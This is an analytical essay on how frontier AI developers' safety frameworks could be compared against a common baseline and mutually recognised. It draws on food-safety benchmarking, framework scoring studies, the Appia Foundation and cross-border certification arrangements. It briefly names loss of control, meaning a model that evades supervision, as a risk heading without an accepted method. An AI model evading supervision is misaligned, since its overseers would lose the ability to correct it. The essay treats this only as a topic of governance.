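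In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, agreed with Anthropic that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. However, METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold for accelerated AI progress. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before the filing, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But a threshold crossed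 through a forecast is awkward for outside assessors, because nobody can check it by repeating a test.

Frequent revision is another difficulty. Anthropic's public record of changes (2026) lists four versions of the policy between February and May, and a fifth followed in July. GFSI allows up to 12 months for a single comparison, so a policy could change several times before the comparison is finished. Even small edits can matter. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. A buyer worried about bribed employees would have had good reason to accept the policy before the change and reject it afterwards.

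### What company frameworks and standards can learn from each other

The most systematic comparison of developers' policies with international standards is *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), by a group led by researchers at Oxford. The group studied five frontier safety frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, chosen because they were among the most established, not because they were the best. It compared them mainly with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and drew on product safety and medical device standards where these helped.

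Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks are stronger than general standards on the specifics of frontier AI. The developers name particular dangers and the capabilities that would signal them. Some use quick tests to decide which models need more thorough ones, a practice the researchers rarely found in general standards. Some companies also have channels for reporting serious incidents, or have outsiders attack their safeguards to test them. Their policies describe precautions, such as filtering harmful requests and releasing a model in stages, that hardly appear in ISO/IEC 23894.

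The standards are better than company frameworks at getting an organisation to explain its risk judgements. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation should consider how to define likelihood and consequences, measure them consistently, and account for several risks occurring together. Companies usually skip this step in their frameworks. They describe what happens when a model reaches a given capability, but seldom explain why they set the threshold there or how likely a catastrophe would be on either side of it. In aviation, by contrast, the accepted limit for catastrophic failures is fewer than one per billion flight hours, so an engineer can at least ask whether a design meets it. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether a developer's thresholds for different dangers represented similar levels of risk.

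The standards do not all define risk the same way. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can include good effects, while the medical-device standard combines the probability of harm with its severity. OpenAI uses "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, a company could release a more dangerous model each year without its marginal risk rising much, as long as its competitors did the same.

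Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two traditions, which seems sensible. They left ISO/IEC 42001 out of their comparison because it governs an organisation's processes in general, and risk management is only one part of those. This kept the comparison focused, but it also makes it of little use to a buyer deciding whether to accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of a developer's own framework.

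### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sorted the criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Scores for each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework contained nothing relevant, to 100%. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

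Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly by design, since the criteria describe what mature industries do and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. They also calculated that a developer would score 54% if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion, so developers could raise their scores substantially just by copying one another.

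None of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on looking for kinds of danger not yet identified, and none expressed the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. The median score for precautions against losing control of a model was 6%, and seven frameworks contained nothing about internal audit. The frameworks did better at describing how developers decide whether to release a model, with ten scoring at least 50%.

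A high score shows that a company has made detailed promises. The method cannot show whether those promises are good or whether the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document despite having promised to share test results. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Their results are not fully independent of those of Ziosi and colleagues, because Siméon Campos of SaferAI is an author of both papers and was the lead author of the earlier framework from which the 65 criteria derive.

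The choice of criteria can change how developers rank. AI Lab Watch, another project that rates developers, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The SaferAI assessment put Meta slightly ahead because it counted only written commitments, not safety research, and Google DeepMind's text is full of phrases like "if deemed necessary". Whoever writes a common baseline for AI will also have to decide what to count, and some developers will gain or lose by that decision.

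In 2024, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed a grading rubric that was a forerunner of SaferAI's assessment. According to Stelling and colleagues, the rubric had seven broad criteria, such as robustness, with grades from A to F, but Alaga's group did not apply it to any company. SaferAI's much longer list of criteria makes individual judgements easier to check, but it has not made them last longer. Anthropic rewrote the highest-scoring framework, its version 2.2, soon after the assessment closed.

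### Crosswalks between official texts

Governments and standards bodies usually compare their frameworks using a crosswalk, a table that lists the provisions of one beside the corresponding provisions of another. NIST has published several for its AI Risk Management Framework. In 2023 it produced one with Singapore, whose AI Verify programme combines questions about a company's processes with software tests of its AI systems. Other crosswalks link ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's framework and to AI Verify.

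With these tables, a company that already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can look up which of its documents bear on a particular NIST recommendation and reuse them. Blank cells show where one text covers a subject that the other leaves out.

A filled cell is harder to interpret. In a crosswalk between the Anthropic and OpenAI policies, the thresholds for automated research would share a row because both concern AI that accelerates AI progress. The row would not show that one threshold is a doubling and the other a fivefold increase, or that the two companies promise different things once a model crosses the threshold. Terms can also differ in meaning between texts. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, "risk evaluation" in ISO's language means comparing a risk with the organisation's criteria to decide whether it is acceptable. AI developers use "evaluation" for a test of what a model can do,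 which belongs to the earlier stage that ISO calls risk analysis. Someone matching the texts by their headings could easily pair a model test with a decision about whether a risk is acceptable.

A crosswalk also has no pass mark. GFSI's reviewers have to judge whether a programme meets each requirement, but people writing a crosswalk only have to decide whether two passages cover the same subject. NIST and Singapore could therefore publish their table without either agreeing to accept assessments done under the other's framework.

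## How could unlike AI frameworks be measured against one baseline?

A crosswalk can become a basis for recognition only if somebody decides what a framework must achieve and what happens if it falls short. Nobody appears to have done this for frontier safety frameworks yet. GFSI compares a programme's content and governance separately, and the same approach could probably work for AI if adapted to texts that have much less in common than food standards do.

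### From clauses to a decision

The baseline should state outcomes and the evidence needed for each. For theft of model weights, the outcome might be that a well-funded criminal group cannot copy them, and the evidence might be a simulated attack within the past year by people the developer does not employ. A baseline that specified encryption instead would reject all management-system standards, since these leave the choice of controls to the company. If the baseline required only a documented security process, almost any framework would pass.

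The scheme owner then cites the clauses that are relevant to each requirement. One outcome may need several clauses, such as those on access, staff vetting and how long the company keeps its logs. The reviewer should also list clauses that match nothing in the baseline. GFSI gives no credit for these, but the list would help a buyer see what one recognised framework offers beyond another.

Next, the reviewer judges whether the framework covers each requirement fully, partly or not at all. Coverage is full if any company that follows the clauses would achieve the outcome and produce the evidence. It is partial if a company could follow every clause and still fall short, and the reviewer should record how. Stelling and colleagues scored phrases like "we may consider" lower than firm commitments. A reviewer could reasonably be stricter and never treat "may" as full coverage, because an auditor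 could not find a company to be breaching a clause that uses it.

Reviewers should judge a framework's rules for auditors separately from its safety requirements. A framework might require a simulated attack every year but let auditors accept the company's own summary of the results. A combined mark could hide the weak audit behind the strong requirement. Reviewers would often find few audit rules to assess, because nobody certifies companies against frontier safety frameworks and developers have had no reason to write detailed ones.

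Finally, the reviewer applies a decision rule published before the comparison began and sets an expiry date for any recognition. Recognition should apply to a single version of the text and lapse early if the owner changes it significantly. Anthropic revises its policy often, so recognition of "Anthropic's policy" in general would soon refer to a text that no reviewer had read.

Comparing a framework with a baseline is a lot of work, but comparing every pair of frameworks is more. Twelve frameworks need 12 comparisons with a baseline, whereas they make 66 pairs. Each pair needs two judgements, 132 in total, because equivalence can hold in only one direction: framework A may be good enough for people who wanted B while B is too weak for people who wanted A. If one framework is revised, the pairwise method needs 11 new comparisons and the baseline method needs one. The baseline method requires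 extensive rework only when the baseline itself changes, since all 12 comparisons then need at least a partial review.

### Decision rules and what they guarantee

Suppose a baseline has ten requirements, and two hypothetical frameworks are submitted for recognition. The first is a management-system standard. It fully covers eight requirements but leaves the company to decide how well to protect model weights and how dangerous a released model may be. The second is prescriptive. It also covers eight requirements, including the two missing from the first, but it does not require a company to look for new kinds of danger or to correct its procedures after a failure.

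With a pass mark of 80%, both frameworks gain recognition. A health ministry that accepts either certificate can count on only six requirements being met, because each framework lacks two that the other has. The ministry could check which certificate a developer holds and work out which two requirements are missing, but recognition was meant to spare it from comparing frameworks itself.

The guarantee shrinks as more frameworks pass. Each additional framework with two gaps that the others don't share removes two more requirements, so five frameworks that all score 80% could leave the ministry with no requirement that all five cover. Partial marks can shrink the guarantee faster. If partial coverage earns half a point, a framework with six full marks and four partial ones also scores 80%, and two such frameworks might have only two fully covered requirements in common.

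If a framework has to meet all ten requirements, the ministry can be sure of every one, however many frameworks pass. Neither applicant passes at first, but each would have to add just two requirements, which seems manageable. The owner of FSSC 22000 did something similar when it added its own requirements to ISO 22000.

Average scores are better for ranking frameworks than for recognising them. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, xAI and NVIDIA tie at 16% overall. But xAI scores only 5% for treating risks, against NVIDIA's 14%, and makes up the difference by scoring higher for identifying and analysing them. A buyer worried about missing safeguards would not consider the two interchangeable.

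Letting a strength make up for a weakness is defensible when both serve the same purpose. Stelling and colleagues allow this in some cases, such as when a developer that does little rigorous testing itself gets full credit for commissioning rigorous tests from outsiders. The baseline can handle such cases by specifying the outcome and accepting either way of achieving it. Similarly, strict customer vetting might make up for a weaker filter on harmful requests if the developer can show that the combination works against misuse.

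Letting a framework pass without meeting every requirement is much harder to defend when the requirements block different routes to disaster. For example, prompt incident reports do not make stolen weights any less dangerous. One compromise would make six requirements compulsory and ask for any three of the other four, which gives scheme owners some freedom. Buyers could still count on only the six compulsory requirements being met.

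### A duty to set a limit and a fixed limit

Clauses on thresholds are probably the hardest to compare. One framework may require a company to set a limit on dangerous capability, justify it and keep to it, while another may specify the limit.

Say the prescriptive framework forbids the release of any model that helps novices complete more than 30% of a fixed set of planning tasks related to biological weapons. Three companies certified under the management-system framework have set limits of 20%, 30% and 60% on the same tasks, and their auditors have accepted the reasons for each. The first two companies are at least as cautious as the prescriptive framework requires. The reviewer still can't treat the frameworks as equivalent on this point, because a framework guarantees only the caution it requires of every certified company, and the management-system framework allowed the third company's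 60% limit.

Its owner could close the gap by changing the audit rules to let auditors reject any limit above 30% unless the company showed that its other precautions gave equal protection. Records of rejected limits would help show that the rule had some effect. So would a case in which a company held back a model for crossing the company's own limit, though such cases may be rare.

The prescriptive framework has a weakness too. If new research suggested that models become dangerous at 15%, a company could release one at 25% and still comply with the 30% limit. The management-system framework would at least require the company to reconsider its reasons. To match this, the owner of the prescriptive framework would have to publish its reasoning for the limit, review the limit on a schedule and be able to lower it quickly.

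All of this assumes that everyone uses the same test, but a score of 30% on one company's tasks may represent more danger than 50% on another's. Ziosi and colleagues recommend linking thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm, which would give reviewers the common scale that developers' thresholds now lack. Reviewers also have to know whether a limit applies before or after safeguards. A model that scores 40% without safeguards and 10% with them would exceed a 30% limit that applies before safeguards but meet one that applies after. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety aspects in standards, calls for an evaluation of risk at both points, and Microsoft compares the two when deciding whether to release a model.

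A baseline could combine both kinds of duty by requiring a limit no looser than a stated level, written reasons for that limit, and prompt revision when the evidence changes. Where experts cannot agree on the level, the baseline can require only the reasons and the revision, and the notice of recognition should make clear to buyers that no level was required.

### Headings for a frontier AI baseline

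The recommendations of Ziosi and colleagues and the criteria of Stelling and colleagues suggest a first draft of the baseline. The last column shows where developers' frameworks differ or where researchers have no settled method.

| Heading | What a framework would have to secure | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Senior managers answer for severe risks, and a separate body oversees them | Little |
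| Scope | A list of severe risks, with reasons for what is left out | Yes: whether to include manipulation and loss of control |
| Unknown dangers | A working method for finding risks that are not on the list | Partly: methods are immature |
| Definition of risk | A stated definition based on likelihood and severity | Yes: total danger, or only the danger added to what already exists |
| Thresholds | Levels that trigger action, set before testing | Yes: numbers or scenarios, one tier or several |
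| Model tests | Tests that reveal what a determined user could get from the model | Partly: what results imply about real harm |
| Security of weights | Protection against a stated class of attacker | Yes: how capable an attacker |
| Safeguards against misuse | Precautions chosen in advance and tested by attack | Little |
| Loss of control | Precautions against a model that evades supervision | Yes: no accepted method |
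| Stopping | A duty to halt when safeguards are inadequate | Yes: whether it depends on competitors |
| Incidents | Protected reporting channels for staff, and reports of serious incidents | Little |
| Outside review | Independent experts with defined access | Yes: when, and how much access |
| Revisions | A public record of changes, with reasons | Little |

Some of the disputes are about evidence. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers the research on them too immature. Google DeepMind covers loss of control and is the only one of the twelve developers to cover all four kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for. Other disputes, such as whether a developer must stop if its competitors carry on, are about who should bear the burden of caution, and more research may not settle them.

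The disputed headings include most of those that would determine whether a dangerous model is released. Leaving them out would produce an agreed baseline that does little to assess severe risk. A better interim rule would require each framework to include its position on the disputed headings and the reasons for it. Buyers could then at least see which developers measure danger against competitors' models.

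### The lowest common denominator

Howell and Ifayemi's worry about the lowest common denominator is plausible because an organisation that runs a baseline looks more successful when it recognises more frameworks, and the owners of those frameworks will object to any requirement they do not already meet. A baseline limited to what frontier developers already have in common would contain very little. It could not require a senior executive dedicated to risk, for example, for which the median score in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues was 0%.

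Instead of starting from the overlap, a drafting group could begin with the harms it wants to prevent, write the requirements before looking at any applicant, and expect some applicants to fail. It could also use the best provision that any developer has written under each heading. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework built this way would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%. A company that objected to one of these provisions as impractical would have to explain why a competitor had already promised it. The competitor's promise is decent evidence that the provision is feasible by itself, but weaker evidence that one company could adopt all the provisions or that the competitor has carried out its own.

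Recognition might also lower standards, because a developer whose framework goes beyond the baseline could drop the extra commitments without losing recognition. Publishing each framework's extra commitments would make such cuts visible, though it would not prevent them.

Standards could also fall without a common baseline, since some developers measure risk relative to competitors. A baseline that does not move with the competition would at least set a minimum. The objection that a baseline lowers standards is therefore strongest when the applicants negotiate it among themselves, and weaker when it is written by people who are free to refuse them.

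### Freezing immature practice

A baseline could also entrench methods that nobody yet knows to be good. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years and the IEC every three to twelve. A test that was informative when the drafters chose it might be uninformative for models released a year later, but companies would still have to run it to keep their certificates.

How serious this is depends on the heading. Good practice on governance already exists in other industries, and rules such as separating managers from those who oversee them are unlikely to become obsolete with the next model. Risk analysis is much less mature. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, even a framework that combined the best provisions of all twelve developers would score only 39% on it. Most developers address loss of control by describing research they would like to do. Firm requirements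 on risk analysis or loss of control would therefore be partly guesswork.

The drafters could therefore write firm requirements for governance and provisional ones for tests and thresholds. They could keep the required outcomes in the main text and the accepted methods in an annex that they revise more often. A company could use a newer method after showing that it detects at least as much danger as the old one.

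Specifying outcomes but not methods gives auditors more discretion, so two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same company. Frequent revision also requires frequent review. If recognition lasted a year and a comparison took the full 12 months GFSI allows, each framework's next review would have to begin the day it passed the last one. An AI version would need a quicker procedure that mainly covered changed clauses, with a full comparison every few years to catch small changes that had added up.

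### Developers as authors

A frontier developer writes its own safety framework, so it can change a commitment that has become inconvenient. A cheese factory audited against the BRCGS standard cannot do this, because the standard belongs to a separate organisation. The factory has to meet the requirements or choose another programme.

xAI's draft framework, for instance, included specific capability thresholds. Its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final version of the framework, published the following month, did not include them. Stelling and colleagues report this sequence without establishing why xAI made the change. There may have been a good reason. But an auditor who checked the company against the final text would have found no breach of those thresholds, because they were no longer there.

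Penalties can make the problem worse. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine encourages companies to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. A common baseline would counteract the incentive to promise less by setting a minimum that companies could not write for themselves.

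Benchmarking also saves less work when each developer writes its own framework. GFSI can examine one food programme and learn something about every factory certified under it, but a review of Meta's framework is informative only about Meta. Twelve developers' frameworks would need twelve reviews, and the reviewers could just as well compare each company with the baseline directly. The baseline would then work as an ordinary standard, and the developer's framework would be one of the internal policies that an auditor reads. GFSI's method fits better where one text covers many companies, as with ISO/IEC 42001 or the EU's code.

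OpenAI, like Anthropic, has more than one text it could submit for recognition. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to particular regulatory obligations. If OpenAI submitted only the Frontier Governance Framework, the reviewer would need to check that the Preparedness Framework did not allow something different.

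Developers can keep writing their own frameworks, since they know their models best and an outside author would probably miss important details. But a recognition body could require them to give notice of changes, publish a comparison of the old and new wording, and accept that an audit covers the version in force when the audited decisions were made. It could also insist that its own reviewers, not the developer, make the final decision on what an ambiguous commitment means.

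### The Appia Foundation

The nearest current attempt at a shared baseline comes from a group of companies. On 17 June 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit best known for supporting open-source software, announced the Appia Foundation, which will write public specifications for assessing AI models, systems, applications and processes. One layer of the specifications, Requirements and Guidance, will set out what an organisation must achieve, and a second, Assessment Enablement, will set out how an assessor evaluates it. This resembles the pairing of outcomes with evidence. Appia intends to build on existing standards, such as those from ISO and the IEC, rather than replace them.

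Appia's other main idea is to reuse evidence along the chain of companies behind an AI product. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company trains the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's software, and the employer's staff configure it. Under Appia's design, each would provide evidence only for the parts it controls, and the employer could rely on the model developer's existing evidence. Nemko Digital (2026), part of a group that tests and certifies products, says the specifications should define which part of a system an assessor has examined, who is responsible for it, and what counts as good enough.

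Reusing evidence would save a lot of repeated work, but the evidence may not apply to a modified system. A developer may show that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks, and a customer may then retrain the model or connect it to tools that the developer never tested. Medical device makers face a comparable problem when they borrow the risk analysis of a similar device. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the relevant standard allows this only after a systematic evaluation of how the differences could affect hazardous situations. Appia's specifications would need an equivalent rule, or people could use evidence about the original model to support claims about a system that behaves quite differently.

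The thirteen initial members include suppliers of models, platforms and chips (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Arm) and companies that use AI in their own businesses, such as Mastercard, Siemens and Ericsson. Nemko and Naaia work on assessment and compliance, and Armilla AI insures AI risks. Anthropic, Meta and G42, which had three of the four highest-scoring frameworks in the SaferAI assessment, were not initial members. OPAQUE (2026), which sells technology for verifying how AI systems behave while running, announced in July that it had joined.

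Clubic points out that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow, so the authorship problem also applies to this group of companies. Mastercard and Armilla would bear some of the cost if a model failed, which gives them reasons to want demanding criteria and may offset the suppliers' interest in easy ones. The Appia Foundation also plans an advisory board of people from universities, government and civil society, but for now only the foundation's members can join the working groups that write the specifications.

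The insurer's view of Appia's purpose is close to benchmarking. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, argues that no single scheme is likely to capture everything important about an AI system, so the market needs a common basis for comparing several. He adds that insurers need evidence of how likely a system is to fail in use and how much the failure would cost. If Appia's criteria produced that evidence, they would fill one of the largest gaps in developers' frameworks.

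It is hard to judge whether they will, because Appia does not appear to have published the detailed specifications yet. Nemko Digital gave August 2026 as the date for these and a full white paper. It is also unclear how much the specifications will cover severe risks. OpenAI presents Appia as part of the effort to govern frontier models, while the Linux Foundation's announcement gives examples of AI systems now making decisions about loans, schools and jobs.

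The Appia Foundation has deliberately let its Steering Committee decide whether to develop or own assessment schemes. It describes conformity with its specifications as a technical result with no legal status of its own, so each regulator would decide whether to accept that result. The foundation's public plans include neither a pass mark nor a procedure for comparing a rival framework with the specifications.

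## When has mutual recognition held between countries, and when has it failed?

Regulators would decide for themselves whether to accept an assessment against Appia's specifications, as they have long done with foreign assessments of ordinary products. World Trade Organization rules leave them a lot of discretion, especially over whether foreign regulations are equivalent to their own. Before accepting results, a government can ask for talks about the foreign assessors' competence. It has to count accreditation as an indication of competence, but it may still ask for more evidence.

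Governments have used this discretion in different ways. In IT security, they first accepted each other's certificates and later narrowed what they would accept. Five medical device regulators share one audit. A transatlantic agreement worked for telephones but failed for electrical safety.

### Security certificates for IT products

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory evaluates the product, and the national certification body that supervises the laboratory reviews the evaluation and issues a certificate. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), the other member countries accept that certificate, so the manufacturer doesn't need a new evaluation in each of them. Members have to approve a certification body before they recognise its certificates, and they re-examine approved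 bodies from time to time.

A country can also join without issuing certificates. According to notices in Common Criteria's *News and Events*, there were 18 issuing schemes in March 2023 and 36 participants, both issuing and non-issuing, in August 2025. The United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates in 2019 because its cyber security agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant and saw little demand for it, but the country still recognises certificates issued elsewhere. New Zealand made the same change in 2021.

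Certificates come in seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly, not that the product has stronger defences. Members used to recognise certificates up to EAL4 and decide for themselves whether to accept higher ones, as a Spanish test laboratory explained in *Applus+, the first Spanish laboratory recognised for conducting SOG-IS security evaluations* (2013).

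In 2014, the members kept recognition up to EAL4 only for products evaluated against a collaborative protection profile, which sets common security requirements and tests for one type of product. For everything else, the arrangement covers only EAL1 and EAL2, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. If a manufacturer obtains an EAL4 certificate for a firewall based on its own list of security claims, other members now have to recognise the evaluation only up to EAL2, even if they previously accepted EAL4 work from the same laboratory.

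The members' management committee had settled on this direction in Paris in September 2012. According to the CCRA, every nation agreed that shared profiles would help produce repeatable and comparable results, but two objected to the EAL2 limit. The committee's *Vision statement* called for recognition to be based on "the achievable common level" of the profiles. Deeper evaluations seem to have been harder to recognise because they involve more judgement about where to look and which weaknesses matter. Two competent laboratories can then reach different conclusions about the same firewall unless they have agreed on the tests beforehand, and checking their competence more often would not prevent this.

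atsec (2012), a company that evaluates products under the Common Criteria, complained that the limit stopped governments wanting more than EAL2 from sharing the cost of evaluations where no profile existed. Yi Mao, one of its staff, argued that a product might fail to fit a profile because it was innovative. Evaluators have a commercial interest in wide recognition, but Mao's point is good and applies even more to frontier AI, where a new model may have abilities that the test writers didn't anticipate.

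A smaller group of European countries still recognises certificates at high assurance levels, but now only for some products. BSI, Germany's information security authority, reports in *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates* that European governments agreed in 1999 to recognise certificates up to EAL7 from the German, French and British certification bodies, and added the Dutch body in 2009. In 2010, they reduced the general limit to EAL4 but made an exception for smart cards and similar devices certified by those four bodies. According to ANSSI's *International Agreements*, the exception now also covers certain hardware devices with security boxes, and France's certificates are recognised up to EAL7 for both types.

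So governments were willing to accept very demanding evaluations from a few certification bodies for a few types of product. BSI says the countries exchange information continuously through working groups, which probably helps. A German official who has spent years discussing attacks on smart cards with French colleagues has better reason to trust French certificates than one who knows only that France belongs to the arrangement.

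Even the narrower international arrangement has drawn complaints. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports a survey in which 45.9% of participants agreed that the countries where they sell their products do not sufficiently recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. One participant complained about expiry dates. The United States lists a certified product for two years before archiving it, while other countries allow five, so a certificate could be current in Canada but already archived in the United States.

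### One audit for five medical device regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) requires much less trust. An auditing organisation visits a manufacturer once and checks whether its quality system meets the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. The audit combines ISO 13485, a management-system standard for medical devices, with the countries' own requirements. Each regulator then decides how to use the report.

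The regulators themselves check the auditors. In a legal instrument, the Australian Government (2025) defines a recognised auditing organisation as one approved by the programme's Regulatory Authority Council, which consists of the five countries' regulators. Canada has a seat on that council, so a Canadian official does not have to rely on an Australian decision about which auditors are competent.

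The Australian regulator, the TGA, treats audit reports as part of the evidence that a manufacturer has complied with the rules. According to the forum of device regulators from which the programme grew (IMDRF, 2025), TGA staff review these reports at their desks before deciding on a manufacturer's application for the TGA's own certificate. After approval, they look at urgent five-day notices from the programme and at any certificates that are suspended, withdrawn or changed in scope.

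Brazil uses MDSAP audit reports as an input to its assessments both before and after a device goes on sale, according to SGS's *MDSAP in a Nutshell* (2022). It had a practical reason to join, because its regulator's own audits had a backlog of several years, as Quality Digest's *Common Cause IMDRF and Medical Device Single Audit Pilot Program* reported. Canada goes furthest, requiring certification under the programme for every class of device except the lowest-risk, according to MedDeviceGuide's *MDSAP 2026 Revised Audit Approach TGA Migration QMSR Guide*.

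The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been more cautious. In *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*, the FDA says it may accept the reports in place of its routine inspections, but it still inspects companies for compliance with its rules on radiation from electronic products. During the pilot, according to Quality Digest, it also continued to do its own inspections before approving high-risk devices and in response to particular concerns.

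The pilot ran from 2014 to 2016, and the council concluded from it that the programme was viable. The regulators were judging their own project, so this is not very strong evidence. The fact that all five still take part is more persuasive, since any of them could go back to relying on its own inspectors. Regulators from seven other places, including South Korea, Mexico and Kenya, have joined as affiliates.

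The Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) has probably lasted because regulators give up little by joining. If an auditor does poor work, the FDA can send its own inspectors, and Australia's TGA can refuse a certificate the auditor issued. The five countries also didn't need to agree on one set of rules. According to MedDeviceGuide, the United States aligned its quality rule with ISO 13485 only in February 2026, years after the pilot ended. Passing the audit spares a manufacturer some visits, but each regulator can still decide that its device is not safe enough to sell.

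### Two annexes of the same agreement

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (NIST, 1998) committed the European Community and the United States to accept the findings of test laboratories and certification bodies on each other's territory. It has annexes for six sectors, including telecommunications equipment, electrical safety and medical devices. It covered only those findings, so a telephone tested in France still had to meet American rules.

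Each government would choose and monitor the assessors on its own territory, using the procedures and criteria in the annex. Under the preamble, which GMP Navigator reproduces, recognition had to give each party as much assurance as its own procedures. This left open what would happen if one side doubted the other's checks.

The telecommunications annex went into operation. USTR's *1998 U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Joint Committee Decisions* includes lists of approved assessment bodies for telecommunications equipment and for electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's electrical noise disturbs other devices). The lists show that the two governments had accepted particular assessors, but not how many tests manufacturers avoided.

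The European Community suspended all its obligations under the electrical safety annex after numerous consultations failed to produce a satisfactory solution. One reason it gave in its decision concerned on-site assessments of European test bodies, which European governments had carried out themselves. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates electrical safety at work in the United States, normally assesses test laboratories through its own recognition programme. Accepting the European assessments would have meant relying on the judgement of foreign governments instead.

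The regulators are a more likely explanation for why only one annex worked than the agreement's general terms or relations between Brussels and Washington, which were the same for both. In the late 1990s, the US telecommunications regulator was already opening the approval of equipment to private certification bodies, so accepting European ones was a fairly small step. OSHA would have had to change how it worked. The dangers may also have mattered, since a badly tested machine can electrocute somebody, while a badly tested telephone usually causes interference.

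A treaty on AI assessments may not hold, because trade officials can commit a regulator to something it doesn't want to do, and the regulator will still be blamed if a product it let in hurts people. The MDSAP regulators, by contrast, designed their arrangement themselves. The European Union is so far only an official observer of MDSAP, although its 1998 agreement with the United States had an annex on medical devices.

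### How accreditation bodies check one another

Of the four arrangements, the accreditation networks offer the broadest recognition. Global ACI replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), which covered laboratories and inspection bodies, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which mainly covered certification bodies. BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* lists the other subjects Global ACI covers, from producers of reference materials to biobanks.

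A national accreditation body that wants other countries to accept the certifiers it has accredited has to go through peer evaluation. It usually applies to a regional group, such as APAC in the Asia Pacific, and sends its procedures and a self-assessment against the international standard for accreditation bodies. A team from other accreditation bodies reads these documents, visits the applicant's office and examines its files on particular certifiers.

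The team then goes with the applicant's assessors to watch them assess a certifier or laboratory. This is perhaps the most informative part of the evaluation, because an assessor with excellent paperwork may still fail to ask an obvious question. The applicant has to correct any problems the team reports and deal with their causes. A committee of existing members decides whether to admit the applicant, and for which kinds of accreditation. Admission for food safety certification, for instance, does not extend to medical laboratories. Members undergo a new evaluation about every four years, and the global body evaluates the regional groups in a similar way.

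If all this works, a buyer can be reasonably confident that an accreditation body has competent staff and follows sound procedures. The buyer should be less confident in any one certificate, because the peer evaluators observed only the accreditation body, the accreditation body observed the certifier, and only the certifier observed the company. Each of them checked only a sample. The peer evaluators also know that colleagues from other countries will one day evaluate them, which could make them careful about their reputation or a little too forgiving.

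The reorganisation has changed little for certified companies so far. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch* told customers that their existing accreditations remained valid and that they could keep using the old marks during the transition. But an agreement among accreditation bodies does not bind governments. OSHA could accept that a European accreditation body was competent and still insist on recognising laboratories itself.

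### Accreditation as a way to connect AI rules

Faveri and colleagues want to extend accreditation networks to AI. They propose that standards bodies and international organisations first coordinate their work and write standards faster, after which certification and assurance would become the "unifying layer" for AI rules. A separate plan for governments schedules early standards for the first 18 months, verification systems for months 24 to 48, and cross-border integration for months 36 to 60.

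The paper draws its lessons from nanomaterials, an EU directive on environmental data, telecommunications and the architecture of the web. None of these cases is mainly about one regulator accepting another's auditors, so the arrangements for IT products, medical devices and transatlantic trade are a useful further test. One author works for Armilla, the AI insurer that joined Appia. Insurers would benefit from better evidence about AI systems, but the paper declares no conflict of interest.

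The proposal looks strongest for management-system audits. Accreditation bodies already oversee information-security certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42001 auditors do much the same kind of work, which peer evaluators can observe and judge. Extending the existing network would also be much quicker than negotiating a new treaty.

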